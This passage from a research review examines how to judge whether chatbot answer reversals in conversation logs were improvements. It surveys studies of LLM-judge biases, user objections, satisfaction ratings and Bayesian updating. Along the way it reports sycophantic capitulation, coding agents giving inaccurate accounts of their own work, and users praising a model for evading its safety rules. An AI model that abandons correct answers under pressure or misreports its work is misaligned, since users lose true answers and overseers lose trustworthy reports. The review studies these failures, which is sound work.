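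That direction matters for the regressive share. Suppose the same models judged 100 regressive and 100 progressive reversals, and erred at the average rates that Kim and Khashabi measured. Choosing the original answer means calling the reversal regressive. The true share is 50%, but the judges would report:

| How the judge meets the later answer | Apparent regressive share |
|---|---|
| Side by side with the original | 57% |
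| As a user's follow-up with full reasoning | 44% |
| As a user's blunt "The answer should be..." | 16% |

The last row comes from a separate test in which a short, assertive message gave an answer without reasons. Models accepted that answer 84.5% of the time.

A transcript judge reads the same kind of objection, so it may favour the user's answer and report too few regressive reversals. This is an inference, because the models in the experiment were answering a user, not judging a conversation. A judge might be less swayed by the objection because nobody is pressing it to agree. But it also reads the chatbot's concession, which those models did not, and could take it as a sign that the second answer is right.

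The experiment supports showing the judge both claims at once in a fresh session to reduce the influence of the user's message. But models that saw both answers together were still wrong about 38% of the time.

### Order, confident wording and source labels

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured several other cues that can sway a judge. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs of responses that people have already ranked. For most of the cues that concern wording, a language model rewrites the pair to add the cue to the worse response and remove it from the better one. Another model then checks that the better response is still better. The researchers count how many of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong after the change:

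| Change to the pair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better response moves from first to second place | 9.6% | 9.1% | 25.4% | 45.8% |
| The worse response cites an authority | 3.1% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| The worse response sounds more confident | 5.9% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 17.7% |
| The worse response agrees with or flatters the user | 8.1% | 14.8% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
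| A note claims that most people prefer the worse response | 19.5% | 8.8% | 22.6% | 21.7% |
| A phrase such as "wait, let me think" precedes the worse response | 11.9% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 7.1% |

The case in the last row is most like a reversal in a log. The added phrase makes the second response look like a considered revision of the first, although neither response has changed. An apology in a log has much the same effect.

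The percentages partly reflect unstable judges as well as bias. Across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, while GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right. The underlying rankings concern overall quality, so the results may not transfer exactly to factual claims.

Showing an LLM judge each pair of responses in both orders lets the analyst find and set aside verdicts that depend on the order. When the better response came first, Qwen3-8B chose it in 86.4% of pairs. When the order was swapped, it no longer chose the better response in 45.8% of those pairs, so it was right both times in only about 47% of all pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right both times in about 72%.

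Labels identifying who wrote a response also affect LLM judges' choices. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare 100 pairs of answers to explanatory questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped.

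Date labels had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the prompt dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% when the dates were reversed. For Gemini, the figures were 58% and 42%. Some preference for newer answers is reasonable, because facts change, but the labels were false and the text of the answers stayed the same.

A judge still needs the date of the conversation, but the analyst can attach it to the question, as in the sample instruction, so that it applies equally to both claims. The analyst should also leave out the labels "the first answer" and "the corrected answer".

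A judge's stated reasons do not reveal these influences. Marioriyad and colleagues found that the models never mentioned the labels in their justifications and instead cited qualities such as clarity or completeness. Written reasons can therefore help check facts and sources, but they cannot rule out bias.

Zhou and colleagues report that training a judge on examples with deliberately added cues reduced its biases and largely preserved its general ability. They also suggest that reasoning before a verdict helps, since the three reasoning models they tested lost only 10% to 12% of their correct verdicts overall. But Kimi-K2, which they did not count as a reasoning model, also lost about 12%, so general ability could explain the result equally well.

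For most analysts, removing the cues is easier than training a judge to ignore them. Reducing each answer to a bare claim, such as "It opened in 1874" or "It opened in 1878", removes citations, confident phrasing and any noticeable difference in length. The experiments give good reason to do this, since they show that these features can change verdicts, but they do not show how accurate the judge will be afterwards.

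### When search helps and when it misleads

A judge that has no reference can make grading easier by finding a source to use as one. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of gain in *Beyond Case Law* with questions about South Korean fire-safety law. The answer to each question depends on two linked documents. For example, the fire regulations class a floor as "windowless" if its qualifying openings total no more than 1/30 of the floor area, but a decree under the Building Act defines how to measure that area.

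From memory, GPT-4o answered 66.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 60.5%. With both documents, they reached 85.2% and 86.1%. Blind judges and fresh re-answering also rely on memory, so the lower scores are a reason for caution about using either on specialised subjects.

The researchers then withheld the second document, so the correct response was "cannot be answered". GPT-4o chose it 72.1% of the time, and the four other models between 43% and 54%. A judge that finds one relevant page and stops searching may therefore give a confident verdict that the page doesn't support. Newer models may be more careful.

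Chae and colleagues also tried a search method that follows citations from one legal document to the next. It raised the share of relevant documents among the first ten results from 48.7% to 53.3% with one retrieval model, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with another. Further training on legal texts improved two Qwen models' answers when they had both documents, but made them less likely to abstain when one was missing.

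A judge that searches the web may also rely on outdated pages. South Korea reorganised its fire-safety standards in 2022, and Chae and colleagues note that commercial search engines often ranked the superseded versions first. Conversely, a judge working on a 2023 conversation could apply a rule that came into force later. The analyst should therefore ask for the date of each source as well as its contents.

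Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, propose a way to decide when a judge needs to search and when it should give no verdict:

1. The judge first answers from memory and reports how confident it is.
2. If its confidence reaches a threshold, the analyst accepts the verdict.
3. Otherwise the judge searches the web and judges the case again.
4. The analyst accepts the new verdict only if it passes a second threshold. If it doesn't, the judge abstains.

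The thresholds are calibrated by comparing the judge's confidence with known results. Badshah and colleagues prove that this procedure can keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen level. Such guarantees generally require the calibration cases to resemble the cases being judged, so thresholds set on exam questions may not hold for disputes in WildChat. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where the judge abstains, which still count in the denominator.

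### Errors that several judges share

A second judge can catch mistakes that only the first makes, but not a false date that both models learned. Having models answer the question afresh has the same weakness. If five models all answer 1878 because they learned it from one popular site, their agreement adds little to the evidence from that site.

Repeated answers from one model are even weaker evidence because they measure the model's consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

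The chatbot that produced the reversal, or a closely related model, is an especially poor judge. Kim and Khashabi had each model compare its own earlier answer with another model's. When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it failed to choose the right one 44% of the time. In a log, such a judge would tend to favour the chatbot's first claim, so it would label some progressive reversals as regressive.

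This tendency could reflect shared knowledge or self-preference, in which a judge favours text from its own model family. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference using questions about images. In each conversation, the model first answered correctly, and a user then asserted a wrong answer. Judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families labelled whether the model had given in.

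The three judges showed no consistent preference for their own model families. After adjustment for how strict each judge was overall, the GPT judge was 4.3 percentage points more lenient towards the GPT model's reasoning, the Claude judge was 7.7 points harsher towards the Claude model's, and the Gemini judge was neutral. However, all three judges had the correct answer, and a judge without it has more room to favour an answer that resembles its own.

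The same study shows what judges still disagree about when they have a reference. Two judges, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled each response, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview was called in when they differed. That happened in 23.2% of cases where the user's pressure came with the question and 19.8% of cases where it came in a second turn. But the judges were giving three labels, and a difference on any one of them was enough:

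| Label | Disputed when the pressure came with the question | Disputed when it came in a second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Did the final answer change to the user's wrong answer? | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Did the reasoning give way to the user? | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| Where in the reasoning did the shift begin? | At least 11.2% | At least 13.6% |

The last row is the total minus the other two rows. People also found it difficult to label where the shift began. When three of the researchers labelled a sample of 200 cases, the kappa between pairs of them was only 0.35 to 0.46 for this label, compared with at least 0.84 for the other two. The 23.2% is therefore not evidence that judges with a reference often disagree about whether an answer changed.

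The third judge, Gemini, settled every disputed case but was not necessarily more reliable than the first two. It marked 70.1% of GPT-5.4 Mini's responses as having sycophantic reasoning, while the other two averaged 42.5%. Because Gemini decided few of the labels that mattered most, the final labels still agreed closely with the human majority, with a kappa of 0.94 for answers and 0.93 for reasoning. Islam and colleagues repeated their analysis without the disputed cases, and the types of pressure ranked in almost the same order. Dropping disputed cases is a useful check on a comparison like this one, but it could bias a regressive share.

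Using judges from different companies may not remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several judges, including Gemini and DeepSeek models, with existing labels for graded responses. On all seven datasets with an ordered scale, the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. Shared errors could explain this, but so could inconsistent human grading, because two accurate judges would then agree with each other more than with the graders.

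The study also tested two possible remedies. Giving the judges more reasoning effort changed each one's accuracy by at most half a percentage point overall. A cascade, which sends some cases from one judge to another, reached 80.0% on the medical dataset HealthBench, compared with 78.5% for the best single judge. The improvement is small, and the analyst needs labelled cases to set the cascade's thresholds.

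*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method in which a second model reads the first model's answer without writing anything. The method calculates a disagreement score from the probabilities the second model assigns to words. Having the second model write a verdict takes ten to a hundred times as much compute. The score could help an analyst choose which reversals to send to an expert, but it would be low for a wrong answer if both models make the same error.

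### Huang's labels for real disagreements

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers. Huang used LLM judges to label correctness in real disagreements from WildChat. The study is about users' reactions, not reversals, but its judges also had to decide who was right without an answer key.

Huang looked for replies in which the assistant challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. A text-matching program ranked possible challenges, and only the top 0.6% went forward. A second ranking and a GPT model picked out possible endorsements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then checked whether each reply was a challenge or an endorsement, without access to the user's response. The final set had 868 challenges and 953 endorsements, with one reply from each conversation.

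GPT-6.1 Sol read each user's next message on its own and labelled whether it was pushback, meaning that the user doubted or rejected the assistant's reply or insisted on their own position. A judge also rated whether the assistant's position was correct. The table shows how often users who replied pushed back, with 95% confidence intervals:

| What the assistant did | Position judged correct | Position judged incorrect |
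|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | 19.3% (16.2 to 22.5) | 23.8% (17.8 to 29.7) |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% (5.3 to 9.3) | 12.2% (7.9 to 16.4) |

By these labels, users reacted more to whether the assistant disagreed with them than to whether it was right. But the difference between correct and incorrect positions depends on labels that two judges often assigned differently. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the challenges, kappa between the judges was 0.52. If each judge called about half of the positions correct, they would have disagreed on roughly one case in four.

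The gap in pushback between correct and incorrect challenges was also almost three times as wide with Opus's labels. Opus's smaller sample may explain some of the increase, so it's unclear which judge was more accurate.

Huang worried that the judge might share beliefs with a model in the study. Besides real users, the study included a GPT-based simulator that wrote its own reply as the user. The simulator pushed back after 21.1% of the challenges judged correct and 48.8% of those judged incorrect. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, belongs to the same family, so "incorrect" might partly have meant "contrary to what GPT models believe". Opus's relabelling tested for this, and the simulator's pattern held, at 25% and 50%. A quirk of the GPT family is therefore a less likely explanation, but this test would not detect a false belief shared by GPT and Claude.

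The pushback labels also contain errors. On a public set of conversations about recommendations, the detector found only about 45% of the messages that people had marked as disagreement. About 86% of the messages it flagged were correct. Two runs of the detector agreed closely (kappa 0.91), so a judge can be very consistent and still miss more than half of the disagreement. The true pushback rates may therefore be higher than those in the table. If the detector missed more messages after one kind of reply than another, the differences between replies in the table would also be wrong.

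The selection of replies limits the results further. The ranking favoured clear and explicit challenges, and about 20% of users pushed back after these. In a random sample of 50 challenges, the rate was 8% to 10%, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 22%. An analyst who searched for reversals this way would also find the most obvious ones first.

Huang presents the comparison by correctness as exploratory because it was not in the original plan and was added after earlier results were known. The study also has no human labels made under its own definitions, and even the checks of individual messages were done by Claude. Expert labels for a random sample of the 1,821 replies would have shown how often each judge was wrong, which can't be determined from agreement between the judges.

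## What the objection, its reasons and the user's next steps reveal

The log also records the user's objection, any reason she gave, and whether she then thanked the chatbot, left, or objected again. This evidence is available for every reversal without further data collection. Its value depends on how differently users behave when the chatbot is right and when it is wrong.

### Whether an objection is evidence of an error

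Huang's figures for real users suggest that an objection is only weak evidence that the assistant was wrong. Users who replied objected to 23.8% of the assistant's challenges that the first LLM judge rated incorrect, and to 19.3% of those it rated correct. If the two rates were equal, an objection would carry no information about whether the assistant was right.

Bayes' rule turns these rates into the chance that the assistant was wrong, given that the user objected:

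P(wrong | objection) = P(objection | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(objection)

P(objection) = P(objection | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(objection | right) × P(right)

Suppose that 25% of the assistant's challenges are wrong. Out of 1,000 challenges, users would object to about 60 of the 250 wrong ones and 145 of the 750 right ones. The chance that a challenge was wrong, given an objection, is then 60 out of 205, or about 29%. The second judge's labels make an objection more informative:

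| Labels from | Users objecting when the assistant was right | Users objecting when it was wrong | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error after a reply without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 19.3% | 23.8% | 29% | 24% |
| Second judge | 13.8% | 26.6% | 39% | 22% |

The confidence intervals for the first pair of rates overlap, so the true difference could be zero. The second pair comes from just 28 objections: 11 among 80 challenges the judge rated correct and 17 among 64 it rated incorrect.

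Huang's sample also covers only replies that disputed a view the user had stated. Such a user may object only to defend that view. The woman who asked about her town's station had stated no view before the chatbot answered, so her objection could be better evidence of an error.

Even by the second judge's labels, an objection is weak grounds for changing an answer. For an error to be more likely than not after an objection, the chance of error beforehand must have been above 34% by the second judge's labels, or 45% by the first's. These figures are averages over all objections, and an objection that quotes a document may deserve far more weight than a bare "no".

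Small differences in these rates can still greatly change the regressive share. A chatbot that gave way to every objection would abandon a right answer 71% of the time by the first judge's labels and 61% by the second's. If it gave way only as often as GPT-4 did in Laban and colleagues' experiment (on 10.4% of right answers and 30.3% of wrong ones), about 46% of its reversals would abandon a right answer by the first judge's labels and about 35% by the second's. This calculation combines unrelated studies, so neither number is an estimate for a real log.

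### What a correct objection adds

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, take a more favourable view of what users contribute. They started with answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, and had another model plant an error in each answer. There were four types of error:

- Reversed cause and effect. An answer that says high inflation made a central bank raise interest rates now says that the higher rates caused the inflation.
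- A missing detail. A database command that deletes inactive users loses its condition and deletes every user.
- A swapped name. The instructions tell the user to import the wrong software library.
- Reversed logic. An installation that should go ahead only for administrators now goes ahead only for everyone else.

The model that planted each error also wrote three pieces of feedback, which told the chatbot how to fix the error, pointed out the problem without a solution, or said only that the answer was wrong. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, and an LLM judge that knew the intended fix checked whether they had succeeded:

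| Model | No feedback | Told only that the answer was wrong | Told what the problem was | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

Even just saying that something was wrong helped, and giving reasons helped more. But all the feedback was correct, because the model that wrote it had planted the errors. The experiment measures how much a correct objection helps a chatbot, while Huang's figures concern how often users object when the chatbot is right. Correct objections can be very useful even if objections in general are poor evidence that the chatbot made a mistake.

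The researchers also took 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, after removing remarks that reflected one user's wishes, such as asking for a pasta recipe and then saying it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed this filter, so much of what looks like criticism in a log may be unrelated to correctness. With the remaining feedback, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues, compared with 70% without it. Qwen3-8B resolved 53%, compared with 26%.

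These real cases are weaker evidence about whether the new answer was correct. "Resolved" means the new answer addressed what the user had said, and nobody established that the user was right. If a user wrongly insists on 1878, a chatbot that changes 1874 to 1878 still counts as having resolved the feedback. Human checkers also agreed poorly with the judge on the real conversations (kappa 0.24), although they agreed well on the planted errors (0.81).

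The claim that models cannot detect the signal comes from a further test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which a model fixed the issue with feedback but not without it, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the two answers. On the planted errors, the judge preferred the fixed answer in 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 80.9% of Qwen3-8B's. On the real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. The judge could declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily prefer the unfixed answer in the remaining cases. The figures for real conversations also depend on the doubtful labels of which issues were resolved.

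The researchers suggest that a model judges answers less accurately when it can't correct the error by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if it could fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% if it needed feedback. A user's specific complaint may therefore point to an error that an LLM judge would miss. This is a good reason to send the case to an expert when the judge and the user disagree, but not to side with the user automatically.

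One result supports reducing each answer to its disputed claim. When the judge compared an original answer with a damaged copy that differed only by a small edit, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. The improved answers differed in many ways, and the judge seems to have given too much weight to their style.

### Feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. (They dropped one LMSYS conversation from the counts because of a labelling error.) Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a turn contained feedback and 0.60 for its exact type. The table shows how many turns contained feedback:

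| User turn | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of this feedback was negative, especially in later turns. But the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier collection of conversations known to contain feedback, so the counts overstate how common feedback is in that log. The WildChat sample was random but small. In both logs, only some of the feedback disputes a claim.

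Liu and colleagues then tested whether such feedback could improve a model. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, either with the criticism in view or from the original request alone, and trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of short questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 after training on WildChat answers rewritten with the criticism, compared with 6.38 after training on those rewritten without it. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, including the criticism lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8.

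The researchers suggest that criticism often reveals a wish the user left out of the request. Training on this criticism could teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with short questions but may hurt when the instructions are complete. This explains why feedback was a noisy training signal. Neither benchmark, however, tests whether users' factual objections were right.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead, though both explanations could be true. Liu and colleagues compared the rewritten answers using a reward model, which often gave higher scores to those written without the criticism. Such a model could miss real corrections, as the judge did in the planted-error experiment.

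One of the reward model's comparisons is close to judging a reversal. It scored the chatbot's original answer against the chatbot's own next reply, after the user's criticism:

| What the reward model saw | Preferred the later reply, LMSYS-Chat-1M | Preferred the later reply, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the criticism | 58% | 74% |
| The request alone | 25% | 29% |

Showing the criticism turned a clear preference for the earlier reply into a preference for the later one, even though the replies were the same. Some of this shift is reasonable, because a reply to "make it shorter" makes little sense without that request. But in a factual dispute, the user's complaint should not determine which date is correct. A reward model that sees the complaint may be scoring whether the chatbot did what the user asked.

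### Complaints in coding sessions

In a coding session the user can run the agent's code, so a complaint may be based on a test. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat, across 1,639 repositories. They looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back.

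GPT-5.4 flagged 29,896 such episodes, and a second pass kept 16,118 as well supported by the conversation. In some of the discarded episodes, the model had marked the agent's behaviour as a problem although the developer had not complained. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. The most common problems were violations of an explicit instruction (38.3% of episodes), misreadings of what the developer wanted (27.0%) and inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work (22.6%). Faulty code appeared in 17.8%. An episode could have more than one label.

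Requiring a visible complaint makes the labels easier to verify, but it leaves out every error that a developer fixed silently or never noticed. Tang and colleagues point out that this affects some categories more than others. A developer who sees an agent ignore an instruction will probably say so, while one who spots a small bug may just fix it in the editor.

Suppose an agent violates 100 instructions and makes 100 small coding errors. If developers complain about 80 of the violations and 30 of the errors, violations will make up 73% of the complaints, although the two problems were equally common. A log of reversals could be skewed in the same way, because it contains only the answers that somebody disputed.

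Outcomes are even less visible than errors. In 90.67% of episodes, the conversation did not show whether anyone had resolved the problem. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The 91.49% figure is high partly because an episode needed a correction or complaint to enter the dataset. An agent that fixed a mistake before anyone complained would not have been counted, so these figures don't show that agents rarely correct themselves.

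A complaint in these sessions is therefore better evidence that the developer was dissatisfied than that the agent's code was wrong, unless an analyst can reproduce the failure it describes. When the developer doesn't report further problems, the new code may work, or the developer may have stopped using it.

### Thanks, silence, repeated objections and reuse

What the user does after a reversal has similar ambiguities. Suppose that the chatbot has just changed the station's opening year from 1874 to 1878:

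| The user's next step | How it could support 1878 | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks the chatbot | She has checked the date. | She already believed 1878 and is pleased that the chatbot agrees. |
| Leaves | She has the answer she needed. | She has given up or gone to look elsewhere. |
| Objects again | It does not support 1878. | She may be wrong about both dates, so it doesn't refute 1878 either. |
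| Asks for the text of a plaque with the date 1878 | She trusts the date enough to use it. | She may trust it only because the chatbot gave it. |

A user's thanks are weakest as evidence when she proposed the new answer herself. If she wrote "it was 1878" and the chatbot agreed, she is thanking it for accepting what she already believed, so counting both her objection and her thanks as evidence would count her opinion twice. Her thanks would be stronger evidence if she had named no date and then reported finding the chatbot's new date on a photograph of the opening.

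Users also rarely thank the assistant, and they do so more often when it agrees with them. In Huang's sample, 5.5% of users who replied acknowledged the assistant's message after it endorsed their view, compared with 2.1% after it challenged them. Liu and colleagues found that some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M praised a model for getting around its safety rules, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Such praise is for compliance and doesn't indicate whether a statement was true.

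Silence is hard to interpret because a log doesn't show why a conversation ended. Real users in Huang's study were slightly more likely to leave after a challenge than after an endorsement, so an analyst who treats every departure as acceptance would count some annoyed users as satisfied. Most WildChat conversations end after a single exchange anyway.

A user who objects again is rejecting the new answer too. If the chatbot changes a date from 1874 to 1878 and the user replies "no, it was 1881", both of the chatbot's answers may have been wrong. But the user may also be testing how many times the chatbot will change its mind.

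Reuse is most informative when it also tests the answer. A user who pastes the chatbot's revised code into a program and returns with an error from a later line has probably got past the original failure. Putting a date on a plaque doesn't test whether the date is right. The analyst should note what the user did and whether it could have exposed a mistake, then look up any source the user mentioned. If the user gave a newspaper's name and date, the analyst can find that issue even if the user misquoted it.

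### Why satisfaction is weak evidence of truth

Ratings have the same problem as a passing "thanks", though they seem more direct. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of an assistant by varying the instructions given to GPT-5.4 mini. One prioritised accuracy and independent judgment, two were agreeable to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test when no user was pressuring them.

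The assistants' accuracy diverged when a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the accuracy-focused assistant finished with 81.9% of its answers right, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly agreeable version and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one.

In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four assistants. The accuracy-focused assistant received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. Ratings of the baseline and the two agreeable versions did not differ significantly, despite the large gap in how well they kept to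 correct answers.

Naveed and Fain's results show that users can be highly satisfied with a chatbot that has a strong tendency to give up right answers, so an analyst can't infer from user satisfaction that a chatbot's reversals were improvements. The results don't show that people prefer false answers, because the accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, and the policy questions had no reference answers. The instructions also changed both the assistants' tone and their willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked the accuracy-focused version's tone. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both limits.

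OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively eager to please. The update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable results and released it. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

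OpenAI believes user ratings probably contributed to the shift because they can favour agreeable responses. The same update included several other changes, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Negative ratings could therefore help an analyst find failures even if positive ratings are weak evidence that a response is true. Similarly, a specific objection is worth investigating, but the absence of one doesn't show whether the reversal was correct.

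### Comparing a reversal with Bayesian updating

If users' reactions can't establish whether the new answer was true, an analyst can still ask whether the chatbot responded sensibly to what the user said. *BASIL* does this with probabilities. It asks a model four questions about a claim X and a piece of evidence E:

1. How likely is X before seeing E?
2. How likely would E be if X were true?
3. How likely would E be if X were false?
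4. How likely is X now that E is known?

Bayes' rule gives what the fourth answer should be, based on the first three. The model's Bayesian error is the difference between that result and its actual fourth answer.

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the station opened in 1878. It then sees a newspaper report with that date, which it considers 80% likely to exist if the date is right and 20% likely if it is wrong. Its new probability should be

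(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

If the model answers 90%, it has moved too far. If it answers 40%, it has not moved far enough.

*BASIL* measures how much of a shift is due to the user by repeating the last question under three conditions. The model sees the evidence alone, the evidence with a named third person's belief in X, or the evidence with the user's belief in X. A third person's opinion is also information, so the extra shift when the opinion is the user's is a better measure of sycophancy than the total shift.

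*BASIL* measures this movement in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p. With one way of asking for probabilities, the user's belief moved Llama 3.2 3B by 0.624 more than a third person's did, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 65%. For GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the extra movement was only about 0.07, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 52%. The models predicted how a conversation would end, judged whether an action was moral, and judged whether one was acceptable in a given culture.

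Sycophancy did not always make the models less consistent with Bayes' rule. If a model had moved too far towards the outcome the user favoured, agreeing with the user usually increased its error. If it had moved too little, agreeing brought it closer to the correct probability. The researchers treat the second case as being right for the wrong reason, since the user's opinion happened to offset a separate error.

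A log lacks almost everything this comparison needs. It contains answers such as "It opened in 1874", but no probabilities for the date or the evidence. It also records only one version of each conversation, so an analyst can't see how the chatbot would have responded if someone other than the user had held the opinion.

Rerunning the conversation could supply some of these numbers if the same model is still available. But the added questions might change its behaviour, and the probabilities would come from the rerun, not the original exchange. Using another model would measure that model's probabilities instead.

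Even a complete set of probabilities would show only whether the model updated consistently, because a model whose initial probabilities are wrong can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still give the wrong date.

### Sycophancy as updating on context

*BASIL* treats a user's opinion as possible evidence. Shapira and colleagues go further and argue that factual sycophancy is mostly a fault in the useful process by which models revise answers in response to new information. On this view, a chatbot that changes its answer to 1878 after a user says "that's wrong" is giving too much weight to an unsupported claim, not necessarily trying to please the user.

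Tests of this idea used two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), with multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. The models then received prompts in which different sources endorsed a plausible wrong option. They followed credible sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

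In another test, the prompt specified either that the user would see the model's answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. If the models had been agreeing only to please the user, the effect should have shrunk when the user could not see the answer.

Finally, the researchers tested whether sycophancy and updating from reliable sources share a mechanism in two small open models. They set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, while their performance on other tasks barely changed. The researchers then selected weights that supported updating from reliable sources, and about a third of these were also on the sycophancy list. When they repeated the selection for sycophancy, the lists overlapped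 by 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours seem to share only part of their mechanism.

Deference to the user may still explain some reversals. An unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which agrees with *BASIL*. Training on human approval could also have taught chatbots to defer to users, and that habit could persist even when the prompt says the user won't see the answer.

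The argument is a reason for labellers to record what support the user offered and not to guess at the chatbot's motive. "You're wrong", "I'm a railway historian" and a quotation from a dated newspaper should have different codes, even if the chatbot replies to all three in the same words. Shapira and colleagues do not set a rule for how much weight a claim of expertise deserves, and they note that most real conversations fall between the clear cases. The labelling instructions therefore need such a rule, because without it two careful labellers will disagree about whether the same reversal was warranted.

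### Sycophancy in requests for personal guidance

Researchers can judge conduct across very large numbers of conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and a classifier found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

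Another automated classifier looked for sycophancy. It considered whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to the merit of an idea, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all the guidance conversations. The rate was 18% in conversations where people pushed back and 9% in those where they did not. (The overall rate and the rate without pushback are both 9% after rounding, because most people did not push back.)

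Anthropic concludes that Claude is more likely to be sycophantic under pressure. The topic could explain some of the nine-percentage-point difference between conversations with and without pushback, since people pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and relationship conversations also had a high sycophancy rate of 25%. But a rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the topic explains only about one of those nine points. The definition of sycophancy may explain more. It includes failing to maintain a position when challenged, which can happen only if somebody pushes back, so conversations with pushback have an additional way to be counted as sycophantic.

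The classifier was itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. To protect privacy, researchers checked its output by hand only for a small set of conversations that users had agreed to share.

The 18% is the share of conversations with pushback that the classifier labeled sycophantic, not the share of reversals that were regressive. Those conversations include ones in which Claude never changed its answer, and the label covers excessive praise and one-sided agreement, neither of which requires a reversal. The classifier also didn't have to establish that Claude's first position was right, so a sycophantic change could have been from wrong to right or between two acceptable opinions.

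Many of these conversations have no fact for an expert to look up. In one, a person asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its assessment after pushback. Claude Opus 4.7 instead distinguished the messages, which it did not consider clingy, from the anxious thoughts the person had described elsewhere in the conversation. A reader can judge which response took better account of the conversation, but has no reference answer for labeling Sonnet's change progressive or regressive.

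## Estimating the regressive share from imperfect labels

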